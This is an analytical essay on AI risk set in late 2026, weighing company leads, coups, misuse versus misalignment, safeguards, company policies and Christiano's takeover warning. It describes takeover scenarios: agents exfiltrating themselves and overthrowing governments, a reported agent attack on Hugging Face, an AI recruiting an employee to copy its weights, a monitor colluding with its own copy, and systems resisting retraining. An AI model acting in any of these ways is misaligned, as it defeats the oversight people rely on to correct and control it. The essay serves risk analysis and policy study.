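A company could stay only three months ahead of its rival and still become much more powerful. Suppose both companies follow the same path, three months apart. In the simple model of self-accelerating research, progress speeds up if r, the returns to research, is above 1. The table shows the ratio of the leader's software efficiency to the rival's, assuming the leader's first doubling took six months.

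| Months since the leader started | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 36 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 43 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 24 |

With r at 1.2, the leader could run 24 times as many AI workers as its rival by month 43 if both had the same number of chips. With r at 0.83, its advantage would shrink. Slow experiments and long training runs would probably prevent anything as extreme as the bottom right-hand figure, but the advantage could still grow for a while before these delays limited it.

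Rivals could make up for some of this with more chips. At month 36, if five companies had the same number of chips and four were each three months behind the leader, those four could together run slightly more AI workers than the leader. But they would have to cooperate, and having more workers might not make up for those workers being less capable.

A rival could catch up by hiring the leading company's staff, stealing its methods or distilling its models. Keeping a model inside the company makes distillation much harder, and so could lengthen the lead. A speed limit on self-improvement, such as the one Amodei has proposed, could stop the gap from growing if the leading company obeyed it.

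Even a large advantage might not be decisive. The leader would have to use it to do something its rivals could not undo, such as taking control of their computers or of the government that regulates them all. If that took a year, a rival three months behind would reach the leader's starting capability with nine months left to respond.

### How far ahead are the leading companies?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were roughly level on Epoch's index in November 2026, and Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind. This is good evidence that no company has a decisive lead in public models. It is less reassuring about the future, because the scenario *AI 2027* puts its fictional leader's rivals only three to nine months behind, which is similar to the current gap between closed and open-weight models.

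Public models also don't show how capable companies' private models are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic used an unreleased model in its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

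The proof is strong evidence of what at least one private model can do. The broader comparison is harder to assess because its sources are unnamed and the article gives no measure of how much more powerful the models are. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an earlier case, an unreleased model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and other work. It was a noticeable improvement, but smaller than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

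Mills's report is more informative about the gap between these two companies and everyone else than about the gap between the companies themselves. If both have much stronger private models, they would have capabilities that courts, journalists, universities and most governments lack, even if neither company is far ahead of the other. For a coup within one country, that shared advantage could matter more than one company's lead over the other.

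The same sources say that the strongest models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. If so, the companies may have the exclusive access that a coup would need, but not models that reliably obey them. That is little comfort, because solving the control problem would make the models more useful to plotters as well as safer.

Companies have good reasons to restrict some capabilities. When OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, it planned to limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A temporary limit gives defenders time to prepare. If a company instead kept such capabilities permanently for internal use, outsiders would know much less about what it could do, unless it gave independent evaluators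 access.

### What could stop a takeover?

A company that tried to seize power would have serious difficulty overcoming a government's physical force. Its data centres are on land that a government controls, and soldiers or police could cut off their electricity. Banerjee thinks that AI could eventually direct enough robots to give its owner physical power, but that this may take a long time. A president or a general already commands armed people, so AI would need to replace only those who refused to obey. A company's leaders would therefore be more dangerous working with a government than against one.

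Laws would help if enough people were willing to enforce them. South Korea's parliament was able to vote against martial law because its members got into the building, and the troops then withdrew. If AI systems had guarded the doors and obeyed only the president, the same vote might have achieved nothing. Legal checks would work better if they also controlled who could change the AI systems' instructions, and if lawmakers adopted them before the government came to depend on AI.

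A company's refusal to help may not achieve much. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over safeguards. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply its AI for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's worries, and a dispute over terms is very different from a coup. Still, the case shows how easily a government can change suppliers when several companies offer similar AI.

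Employees may be a better check for now. More than two dozen people talked to Axios about debates over unreleased models, which suggests that a plot involving many staff would be hard to keep secret. But this check will weaken if AI takes over more of the companies' research, as it has begun to do at Anthropic. The companies would then need fewer staff, and those who remained would include the executives best placed to misuse the systems.

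Rivals with similar AI could expose a plot, defend its targets or offer the public an alternative. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, therefore opposes measures that reduce competition or restrict advanced AI to a few people, except for narrow limits aimed at specific, measurable risks. Competition protects well against one company taking over if its rivals are close enough behind to understand what it is doing.

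Competition between AI companies protects less well against a government, which might control all the companies on its territory. Foreign rivals could stop that government from conquering the world and still be unable, or unwilling, to stop it from ruling its own people permanently.

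## Where do the two threats overlap, and do the same safeguards help against both?

Someone who wants to black out a city can now give that goal to an AI agent and let it find the weak points, write the code and launch the attack. An agent that chose the target itself would probably do much the same. Ngo (2024), in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, therefore suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean giving it a task to carry out on its own, and only the first step will show whether a person or the AI started it.

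Ngo expects much of the technical work to overlap too. A company that monitors what users ask for can use much of the same infrastructure to monitor what its models do. Testing for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model, is similar to testing for deceptive alignment, because in both cases some untried input could radically change the model's behaviour. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, resembles a message from one AI that leads another to misbehave, such as the "GO" message in the Hugging Face attack.

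Ngo thinks the power of the people or AI systems involved matters more for policy than whether the threat is misuse or misalignment. States have built some of the worst biological weapons, and a state would have advanced AI even if companies didn't release open-weight models, so open models might do more to help its potential victims defend themselves. Many people conclude that companies should not release these models because they treat biological weapons as a terrorist threat. Similarly, a misaligned AI on one rented server poses a very different problem from one in use throughout a major army.

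Ngo instead proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist cell, a law-breaking corporation or something larger. Either the humans or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which, and Ngo thinks defenders usually don't need to find out.

### What the distinction is still good for

Some safeguards work only at the first step. If the harm starts with a request, the model can refuse it, and the company can check who is asking, close the account or call the police. These safeguards don't apply when the harm starts with the model's own aim, because there is no harmful request or guilty customer. Nobody asked the agents in July to attack Hugging Face, so a filter that read only their instructions would have found an authorised hacking test.

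The two threats also begin at different times. Outsiders can't misuse a model until they get access to it, but a misaligned model can do harm while its developers are still training or testing it, as in the July attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts with isolating models during research, then covers alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them, and finally protection against misuse when the public gets access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further in September, saying that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

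This division by date is imperfect, because a company's own staff could misuse an unreleased model. But it shows why a policy that applies only at release would miss much of the danger from misalignment.

Testing also differs between the two threats. To test for misuse, testers can play the attacker and see how much the model helps them. If it can't help much even without safeguards, that is a good argument that it is safe to release. The same argument works for misalignment while models are too weak to do severe harm even if they try, but Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that this might soon stop being true. Once it does, testers can train a copy of the model to attempt harm and see whether the defences stop it. This tests the defences but doesn't show what goals the original model has.

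Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for defences that operate once an attack is under way. Whether the humans or their AI are in charge matters again when people try to end the attack, because arresting the humans would stop a plot they were running but might not stop one run by the AI.

### Cases that are both

Shah and colleagues give an example that combines both threats, in which an AI recruits a criminal to copy its parameters. They suggest using the safeguards for each threat and leave measures designed for the combination to later research. Such measures may be necessary because companies use people to check AI and AI to check people. Suppose that copying a model's parameters requires approval from an employee and from an AI monitor, and that each wrongly approves one harmful request in ten. If their errors are independent, one harmful request in a hundred gets through. If the AI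 has recruited the employee and the monitor is another copy of the same AI, nearly all harmful requests could get through.

The two threats can also overlap when a reckless user misuses an agent and it does more harm than the user wanted. For example, a shop owner might tell an agent to knock a competitor's website offline for a weekend. The agent attacks the company that hosts the site because that is easier, and a hospital on the same servers loses its records. The harm to the hospital was misalignment if the agent knew about the hospital, and a mistake if it didn't. The agent could have prevented all of the harm by refusing the order. But if the owner had only asked for more customers, the agent would have had no reason to refuse, and only limits on its later actions could have helped.

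*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post, argues that the real problem is recklessness. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain and "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, so neither word fits a company that releases a model it suspects is unsafe. The criticism of these words is fair, but there is still a practical difference between a model that follows harmful instructions and one that doesn't do what it is told even when the instructions are good.

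A secretly loyal model is a third mixed case. If an employee has trained it to serve a political faction, it is misaligned from the company's point of view and obedient from the employee's. Ngo's comparison between backdoors and deceptive alignment applies here, since testers might find either with similar methods. The remedies differ, however. Developers need to change the training if it produced the aim by accident, but if an employee planted the aim, the company also has to find that person, who could otherwise plant it again in the retrained model.

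### Does better alignment make misuse easier?

Making AI more obedient could reduce the danger of takeover but increase that of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that alignment techniques make a system predictable and useful for whoever applies them. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method, in which an AI gives much of the feedback used in training, would also make harmful systems easier to train.

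The trade-off is avoidable in principle. An AI that gave weight to everyone's interests would be aligned without serving one group against the rest. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off is likely in practice, because anyone who could retrain such an AI might replace its aims with their own.

Whether alignment helps against both threats also depends on the kind of alignment. Alignment is static if a system's goals match those of some group now, and dynamic if the goals continue to match when the group changes its mind. Dynamic alignment protects people better against an AI takeover, because a statically aligned system's goals can stop matching what they want. But it also gives people planning a catastrophe a system that will keep obeying them whenever their plans change. Partial alignment could be worse than either, if a system was obedient enough to carry out a single catastrophic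 order but not enough to rule out a takeover.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment can still be worth pursuing even if the trade-off is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that better alignment cuts the chance of a takeover from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 5%. The combined risk would fall from 12% to 9%. If the chance of misuse rose to 10% instead, the combined risk would rise to 14%. Nobody has measured either effect, so the trade-off is a poor reason to leave AI misaligned, though it is a reason to work on preventing misuse at the same time.

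Refusal training is the obvious test of the argument. A model that refuses to help make a biological weapon is less useful to a terrorist and no more likely to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count such training as a counterweight, but note that users keep finding ways around it and that a small amount of further training can remove it. They add that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. That is true, but companies sell helpful models, so the realistic choice is whether those models refuse harmful orders.

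Refusal training does much less to stop the people who control a model, because they can train the refusals away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a vastly superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, even against the people who control it. But it would have to protect that goal from retraining, and people worried about takeover most want to avoid systems that resist retraining. If its developers had given it a slightly wrong idea of what counts as misuse, they might never be able to correct it.

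A system could take a middle course by refusing an order without fighting the person who gave it. For example, it could decline to design a weapon and still let its developers switch it off or retrain it. Ordinary users would then get little help in causing mass harm, and developers could still fix mistakes. The remaining danger would come from whoever controls the retraining, so the trade-off is much harder to escape for a company's leaders than for its customers. Companies could reduce that danger by requiring several people to approve any change.

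### Comparing the safeguards

Since outsiders and a company's leaders need different safeguards, the table separates them.

| Safeguard | Misuse by outsiders | Misuse by those who control the AI | AI acting on its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Help | Can make it worse by concentrating power | Help somewhat, by keeping AI out of sensitive settings |
| Security of model weights (parameters) | Helps against theft | Helps little | Helps if it also stops the AI from copying itself |
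| Refusal training | Helps until someone gets around it | Helps little | Helps little by itself |
| Alignment research | Could help or harm | May make it easier | Helps most directly |
| Slower development | Gives defenders time | Helps if it stops one group from pulling far ahead | Gives researchers time |
| Open release | Makes it easier | Spreads power more widely | Allows more research, but nobody can recall the copies |
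| Societal resilience | Helps | Helps if institutions stay independent | Helps against all but the most capable systems |

Different kinds of misuse require different levels of access to a model. Anyone who can send it messages can try to jailbreak it. Retraining it requires a copy of its parameters or a retraining service from the company, and editing its internal representations requires the parameters. Releasing the parameters openly lets anyone do all three. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure whether open release is harmful overall, because it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps powerful AI from being controlled by only a few people. Ngo's example of state weapons programmes shows why the answer may depend on which attacker people fear most.

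Monitoring can protect against both threats, but it requires more computing power. OpenAI's new system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that its most capable models process and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rival that did not monitor its models could therefore do about a fifth more work with the same chips. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model behind the July attack because it underestimated what the model could do.

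"Alignment research" covers work with conflicting effects. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish making AI do tasks reliably, making it good for society and preventing it from taking over. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods helps with reliability, but it might also give a misaligned model a more accurate picture of its situation and so make it better at deceiving its overseers. The size of that effect is an open question. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data and having outside organisations test models both conflict less with these aims.

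Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that social measures involve fewer trade-offs between the two risks. They expect independent risk assessments, clearer legal liability, identity checks on customers and less racing between developers to reduce at least one risk without increasing the other. Slowing particularly dangerous kinds of development, as Amodei proposes, would do the same. The main difficulty is that more than one company has to slow down. Shah and colleagues warn that restraint by careful developers may accomplish little if a careless one races ahead.

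Resilience avoids some of that difficulty because defenders don't need every AI company to cooperate. Patched software is as hard for a rogue agent to break into as for a criminal using the same model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites both malicious actors and the company's own misaligned agents as reasons to strengthen cyber defences. It describes a brief "defender's window" before dangerous capabilities become widely available.

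*alignment is not all you need*, another forum post, predicts that resilience and existing counterterrorism methods will deal with most misuse, but describes misalignment as a much harder problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think social conditions influence misuse more than a sudden takeover. A system powerful enough to defeat every human institution would by definition overcome their defences. That limit applies only at a very high capability level, and resilience would still help against agents like those in July.

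### How companies divide the risks

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July treats weapons and misaligned AI separately at lower capability thresholds and together at higher ones. For each threshold, it describes the safety argument that every leading developer should be able to make.

| What the AI can do | What developers should be able to show |
|---|---|
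| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded teams have not become significantly more likely to do so either |
| Sabotage high-stakes work in which people rely on it heavily | It will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely |
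| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Outside users, company insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The last row comes close to Ngo's position. It covers attackers backed by leading states, employees up to and including the chief executive, and models trained with dangerous goals "deliberately or inadvertently", which includes both secretly corrupted models and those that went wrong by accident. Insiders have become more prominent since May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to stop at the time.

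Anthropic may already be close to this threshold. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was about a doubling, but its range extends well below that, and METR and Anthropic may be using different baselines.

The right-hand column contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence of a significant lead at the automated-research level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February version by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, says it is better to be honest about such limits than to make promises a company won't keep. But it warns that other companies may use the change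 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new public reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its thresholds on capabilities, so one threshold can call for safeguards against both threats. Astra's "critical" rating in cybersecurity is the first that OpenAI has given. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the rating means that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That ability would be dangerous whether a criminal directed the model or it chose its own targets, and OpenAI's plans included measures against abuse as well as work on alignment and monitoring.

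OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the two threats in August, citing the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra. Constantin reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and began rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

### European and Californian rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three mostly concern what people could do with a model, while the fourth concerns models escaping human oversight.

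Naming the risks separately partly addresses Jha and colleagues' criticism that the Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between different meanings of alignment. Without that distinction, an auditor could test a model for demographic bias when the worry was that it might copy itself.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic sets a higher threshold in its own policy, which concerns dangers such as threats to human existence, and addresses California's requirements in separate documents.

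SB 53 covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, which is a form of misuse, and models that evade the control of their developer or user. It also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This category can apply whether a person prompted the act or the model pursued its own goal, so prosecutors and regulators would not have to determine which happened. The law also requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that those models get around oversight.

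## Which assumptions about capability growth does each threat depend on?

None of the main threats strictly requires AI to improve quickly. They differ more in how capable AI must become, how much it must do without human help, who needs access to it, and whether it has to obey. The table compares AI takeover, a gradual loss of control, an attack by a small group, and a seizure of power by the people who control the strongest AI.

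A condition is necessary if the threat would not occur without it, aggravating if it makes the threat more likely or more severe, and irrelevant if it makes little difference. "Higher capability" means a level well above the best public models of December 2026, and a "sudden jump" means a discontinuous increase in capability.

| Threat | Higher capability | Autonomy | Fast growth | Sudden jump | Diffusion | Obedience to the user |
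|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Necessary | Necessary | Aggravating | Aggravating | Aggravating | Necessary that it fails |
| Gradual loss of control | Necessary | Necessary | Aggravating | Irrelevant | Necessary | Irrelevant |
| Attack by a small group | Aggravating | Aggravating | Aggravating | Aggravating | Necessary | Necessary |
| Seizure of power by AI's controllers | Necessary | Necessary | Aggravating | Aggravating | Aggravating if it stays narrow | Necessary |

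These rows don't correspond neatly to misuse and misalignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential risk into permanent outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as gradual disempowerment. Misuse and misalignment can each contribute to both kinds.

### The entries most open to dispute

Fast growth is only an aggravating factor in every row because the level of capability determines what AI can do, while the speed of growth determines when AI reaches a dangerous level and how long people have to prepare. For a gradual loss of control, the most important pace is how quickly organisations hand work to AI compared with how quickly laws and institutions adapt. Organisations could keep handing over work for years after AI stopped improving.

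A company that wants to seize power comes closest to needing fast growth, because a three-month lead over its rivals stays small if progress is steady. A president who already commands an army doesn't need a large lead.

A sudden jump in capability would give people less warning of a takeover and could put one developer far ahead. It could also help a small group of attackers if it came from outsiders finding a much better way to use a released model, since the attackers would gain the new ability on the same day as everyone else. It matters little to a gradual loss of control, in which people lose influence through many separate decisions to replace them.

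Higher capability would worsen the threat from small groups but isn't required for it, because a few skilled people could attempt a mass attack with today's AI or with none. Better AI increases the number of people who could. A gradual loss of control could also begin with today's models, but it could not become complete with them. Leading models still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee, and people keep some leverage as long as companies and governments need them.

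AI autonomy helps hackers a great deal but helps a would-be bioterrorist less, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. A seizure of power requires autonomy, because a plot in which AI only gives advice still depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse.

Diffusion affects each threat differently. A gradual loss of control needs AI to be in use nearly everywhere, though one company could supply it all. A small group that wants to misuse AI needs only its own access. An AI takeover could begin inside a single company, but wide diffusion makes it more likely by adding developers who might make the same mistake. The danger of a seizure of power comes from narrow diffusion, but exclusive access isn't necessary in every case. A company would probably need AI that nobody else had, whereas a government could replace disobedient soldiers with AI that other countries also had.

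An AI takeover could happen even if AI obeyed until it was able to win, so a record of good behaviour doesn't rule it out. A small group planning an attack needs AI that follows harmful instructions, but it can tolerate mistakes because a failed attack often does the group little harm and it can try again. People plotting a coup usually can't try again, so they need AI that obeys much more reliably. A gradual loss of control could happen whether or not AI obeys, because AI that faithfully served each owner could still leave everyone else without influence.

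### Four possible futures

The next table applies these conditions to different futures and shows whether each threat grows or shrinks relative to its level in late 2026.

| Threat | Progress stops at today's public models | Progress continues steadily | Progress accelerates itself and spreads | Progress accelerates inside a few companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Nearly vanishes | Grows, with some warning | Grows most | Grows |
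| Gradual loss of control | Shrinks | Grows most | Grows, but another threat may come first | Shrinks at first |
| Attack by a small group | Grows, then shrinks | Grows | Grows | Shrinks |
| Seizure of power by AI's controllers | Shrinks | Grows slowly | Grows | Grows most |

If companies stopped at the level of today's public models and shelved anything stronger, developers would have as long as they liked to find and fix misaligned behaviour in systems that weren't changing. AI takeover would become very unlikely. It would still be possible, because people might find more powerful ways to use the same models, such as running thousands of them together.

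Attacks by small groups would probably grow at first, because open-weight models would match today's best public models within months, and anyone could then use those capabilities without a company watching. After that, attackers would get no new abilities while software makers kept fixing flaws, so the threat from hacking should shrink. The biological threat would shrink more slowly, since vaccines take much longer to deliver than software updates.

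If progress continues at about 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a company three months behind would trail the leader by about 3.5 points, less than Claude Fable 5.2 gained over the previous record. No company would be likely to gain a decisive lead, although governments could gradually automate their armies and police. Small groups would keep getting new abilities a few months after the leading developers. The threat of a gradual loss of control would grow most, because AI would be able to do more jobs each year without causing the kind of emergency that forces governments to act.

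In the third future, AI takes over AI research and the results spread. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects something like the first half of this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that automation will compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. If progress were ten times faster than today, defenders with a three-month head start would have to deal with as many new capabilities in those three months as now appear in two and a half years.

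All four threats would grow at the same time in this future, which would strain governments even if they could manage each threat alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise treats takeover as one of several "grand challenges". A gradual loss of control might never be completed, because a takeover or a coup could happen first.

If acceleration stayed inside a few companies, small groups would lose access to the newest capabilities, and most of society would have less advanced AI to depend on. The people running those companies, and any government that controlled them, would have far stronger AI than everyone else. The risk of takeover would still grow. Fewer developers could make a fatal mistake, but outsiders would have much weaker AI to respond with and might not learn of the problem in time.

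This fourth future might not last. Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" have recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thinks fixing the companies' security would take months, possibly six to twelve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If thieves can copy the methods that easily, keeping the models private would only delay the third future.

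### Does misuse need only present capabilities?

The claim that misuse needs only the AI we already have, while takeover needs something far stronger, is mostly right about cyberattacks. Small groups already use AI agents for nearly all the work of serious break-ins, and one attack on a widely used software supplier could do enormous damage without any new capability. Such an attack still needs someone who wants that much damage or badly misjudges how far it will spread.

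It is less accurate for biological weapons, because the models in the laboratory trial probably helped novices only a little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert thought the risk of a major epidemic would be five times as high if language models gained several capabilities. On that estimate, four-fifths of that higher risk depends on those gains. Models have since come close to some of these capabilities, so part of the increase may already apply.

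The claim doesn't hold for misuse by the people who control the strongest AI. A coup is also misuse, but it requires AI that can reliably do the work of people who refuse to take part, which today's public models can't do.

"Present capabilities" is also ambiguous, because an ability that exists in one company's model may take months to reach an attacker. In the first of the four futures, misuse could therefore increase for a while even if nobody improved AI.

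### Does takeover need an intelligence explosion?

Steady growth could also produce AI capable enough to take over, if it continued long enough. Going from a 27-hour time horizon to a working year (about 2,000 hours) takes a little over six doublings. That would take 22 months at METR's latest rate, or about three and a half years at the older one, without any further acceleration. AI that could complete year-long projects would be much better at carrying out a long plan, though a one-year horizon doesn't mark the point at which takeover becomes possible.

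Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes influence-seeking systems that people have already put to work throughout society. He called fast progress a possible "key risk factor", but slower progress worried him too. He wrote, "I’m scared even if we have several years".

The claim that an AI takeover depends on an intelligence explosion is more plausible if one system acts alone. If progress were steady, a misaligned system would face others almost as capable, and people could use those to find and contain it. After an intelligence explosion, it might face only much weaker ones. But similar training methods could give several systems similar unwanted aims, and then having many systems would offer less protection than it seems.

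An explosion also matters for takeover within the next year or two, because AI would have to improve a great deal in that time. Erdil puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If Erdil is right, the risk of takeover through an explosion by then can't exceed about 20%, even if every explosion led to takeover.

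### The case that people and organisations set the pace

Even very capable AI might change society slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly, regard it as transformative and take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously.

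Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask how people could make drug testing faster. They reject both the conclusion that AI will change little because of these obstacles and the assumption that superintelligence will remove them. They also point out that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its leaders' assumption that capability alone decides what happens, and that these critics therefore concentrate on slowing capability growth.

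In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They considered both "normal" technologies, even though both transformed society.

If they are right, the threat of a gradual loss of control weakens most, because it depends on companies, courts, armies and ministries replacing people with AI, and their contracts, rules and habits slow that down. Voters and lawmakers would have more time to respond. A seizure of power also becomes harder, at least where it depends on an automated army, since plotters can't order AI soldiers to surround a parliament if the army doesn't have any.

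Slowness in organisations barely weakens the threat of attacks by small groups, and may make it worse. A hospital has to go through procurement and regulatory approval, but a criminal gang attacking it does not, so these procedures delay software fixes more than they delay attackers. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would help small groups but make it harder for one company to gain exclusive power. They call resilience the most neglected defence, and it is particularly useful against this threat.

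Their argument is weaker against a takeover that begins inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them first. AI companies are also among the quickest organisations to use AI, and they most want to automate AI research.

### Christiano's warning of takeover within three years

Christiano gave the opposite view in Toronto the same week Kapoor and colleagues published theirs. He opened the 2026 Hinton Lectures by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped governments would intervene to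 lower it.

A week later, he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down.

These estimates are roughly consistent. Spread evenly, a 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year. If all of the first year's risk came from superintelligence, a total above 10% would imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence, if it arrived, would lead to takeover. Christiano's warning therefore depends on separate judgements about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it.

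Christiano describes a scenario in which agents inside an AI company gain effective control of it and copy themselves out. According to the summary in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), billions of superhumanly capable copies then take control of internet infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is automating its own development. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he argued AI had produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way.

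He admits that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computing power. Kapoor and colleagues would challenge him on this point, because they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof within hours, but testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks of experiments. The evidence so far partly supports each side, since AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but models working alone have failed to match good human research.

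The two sides also disagree about the last part of the scenario. AI needs nobody's permission to control a company's computers, but overthrowing a government involves soldiers, power stations and supply lines, which mostly depend on people. Kapoor and colleagues' argument could apply here, in which case people might have more time even after losing control of a company's AI. Christiano told Patel that humans might have little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Such a system might not need automated armies if it could pay, deceive or threaten enough people.

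Christiano's change of mind gives the warning some weight. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. But his figures are personal judgements, and if the explosion took five years instead of one, his dates would be wrong but his account of the danger could still be right. Kapoor and colleagues argue more convincingly that society as a whole will change slowly than that AI companies will keep control of their own systems.

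His immediate proposal doesn't depend on the exact date. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, since a company that slowed down for safety could otherwise lose its methods to a rival that didn't. This would reduce the danger in the two accelerating futures, but would do little about attackers using models that are already public.

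### What surveys say about the separate threats

Surveys are another way to compare the threats, although few ask about each one separately and fewer still specify how fast AI will improve. In the newest, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and it did not specify how fast AI would improve.

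The models' median answer was 10%. They chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers and competitive pressures in 10%. They almost never chose malicious use, which covered both bioterrorism and using AI for propaganda, censorship and surveillance.

This is weak evidence about the real risk. The models were probably trained on earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The form of the question also exaggerates the difference between causes. If every model assigned 60% of the risk to loss of control and 40% to misuse, all of them would choose loss of control and misuse would score zero.

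*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June of that year, shows more clearly how forecasts depend on AI progress. It asked experts to consider two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

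| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
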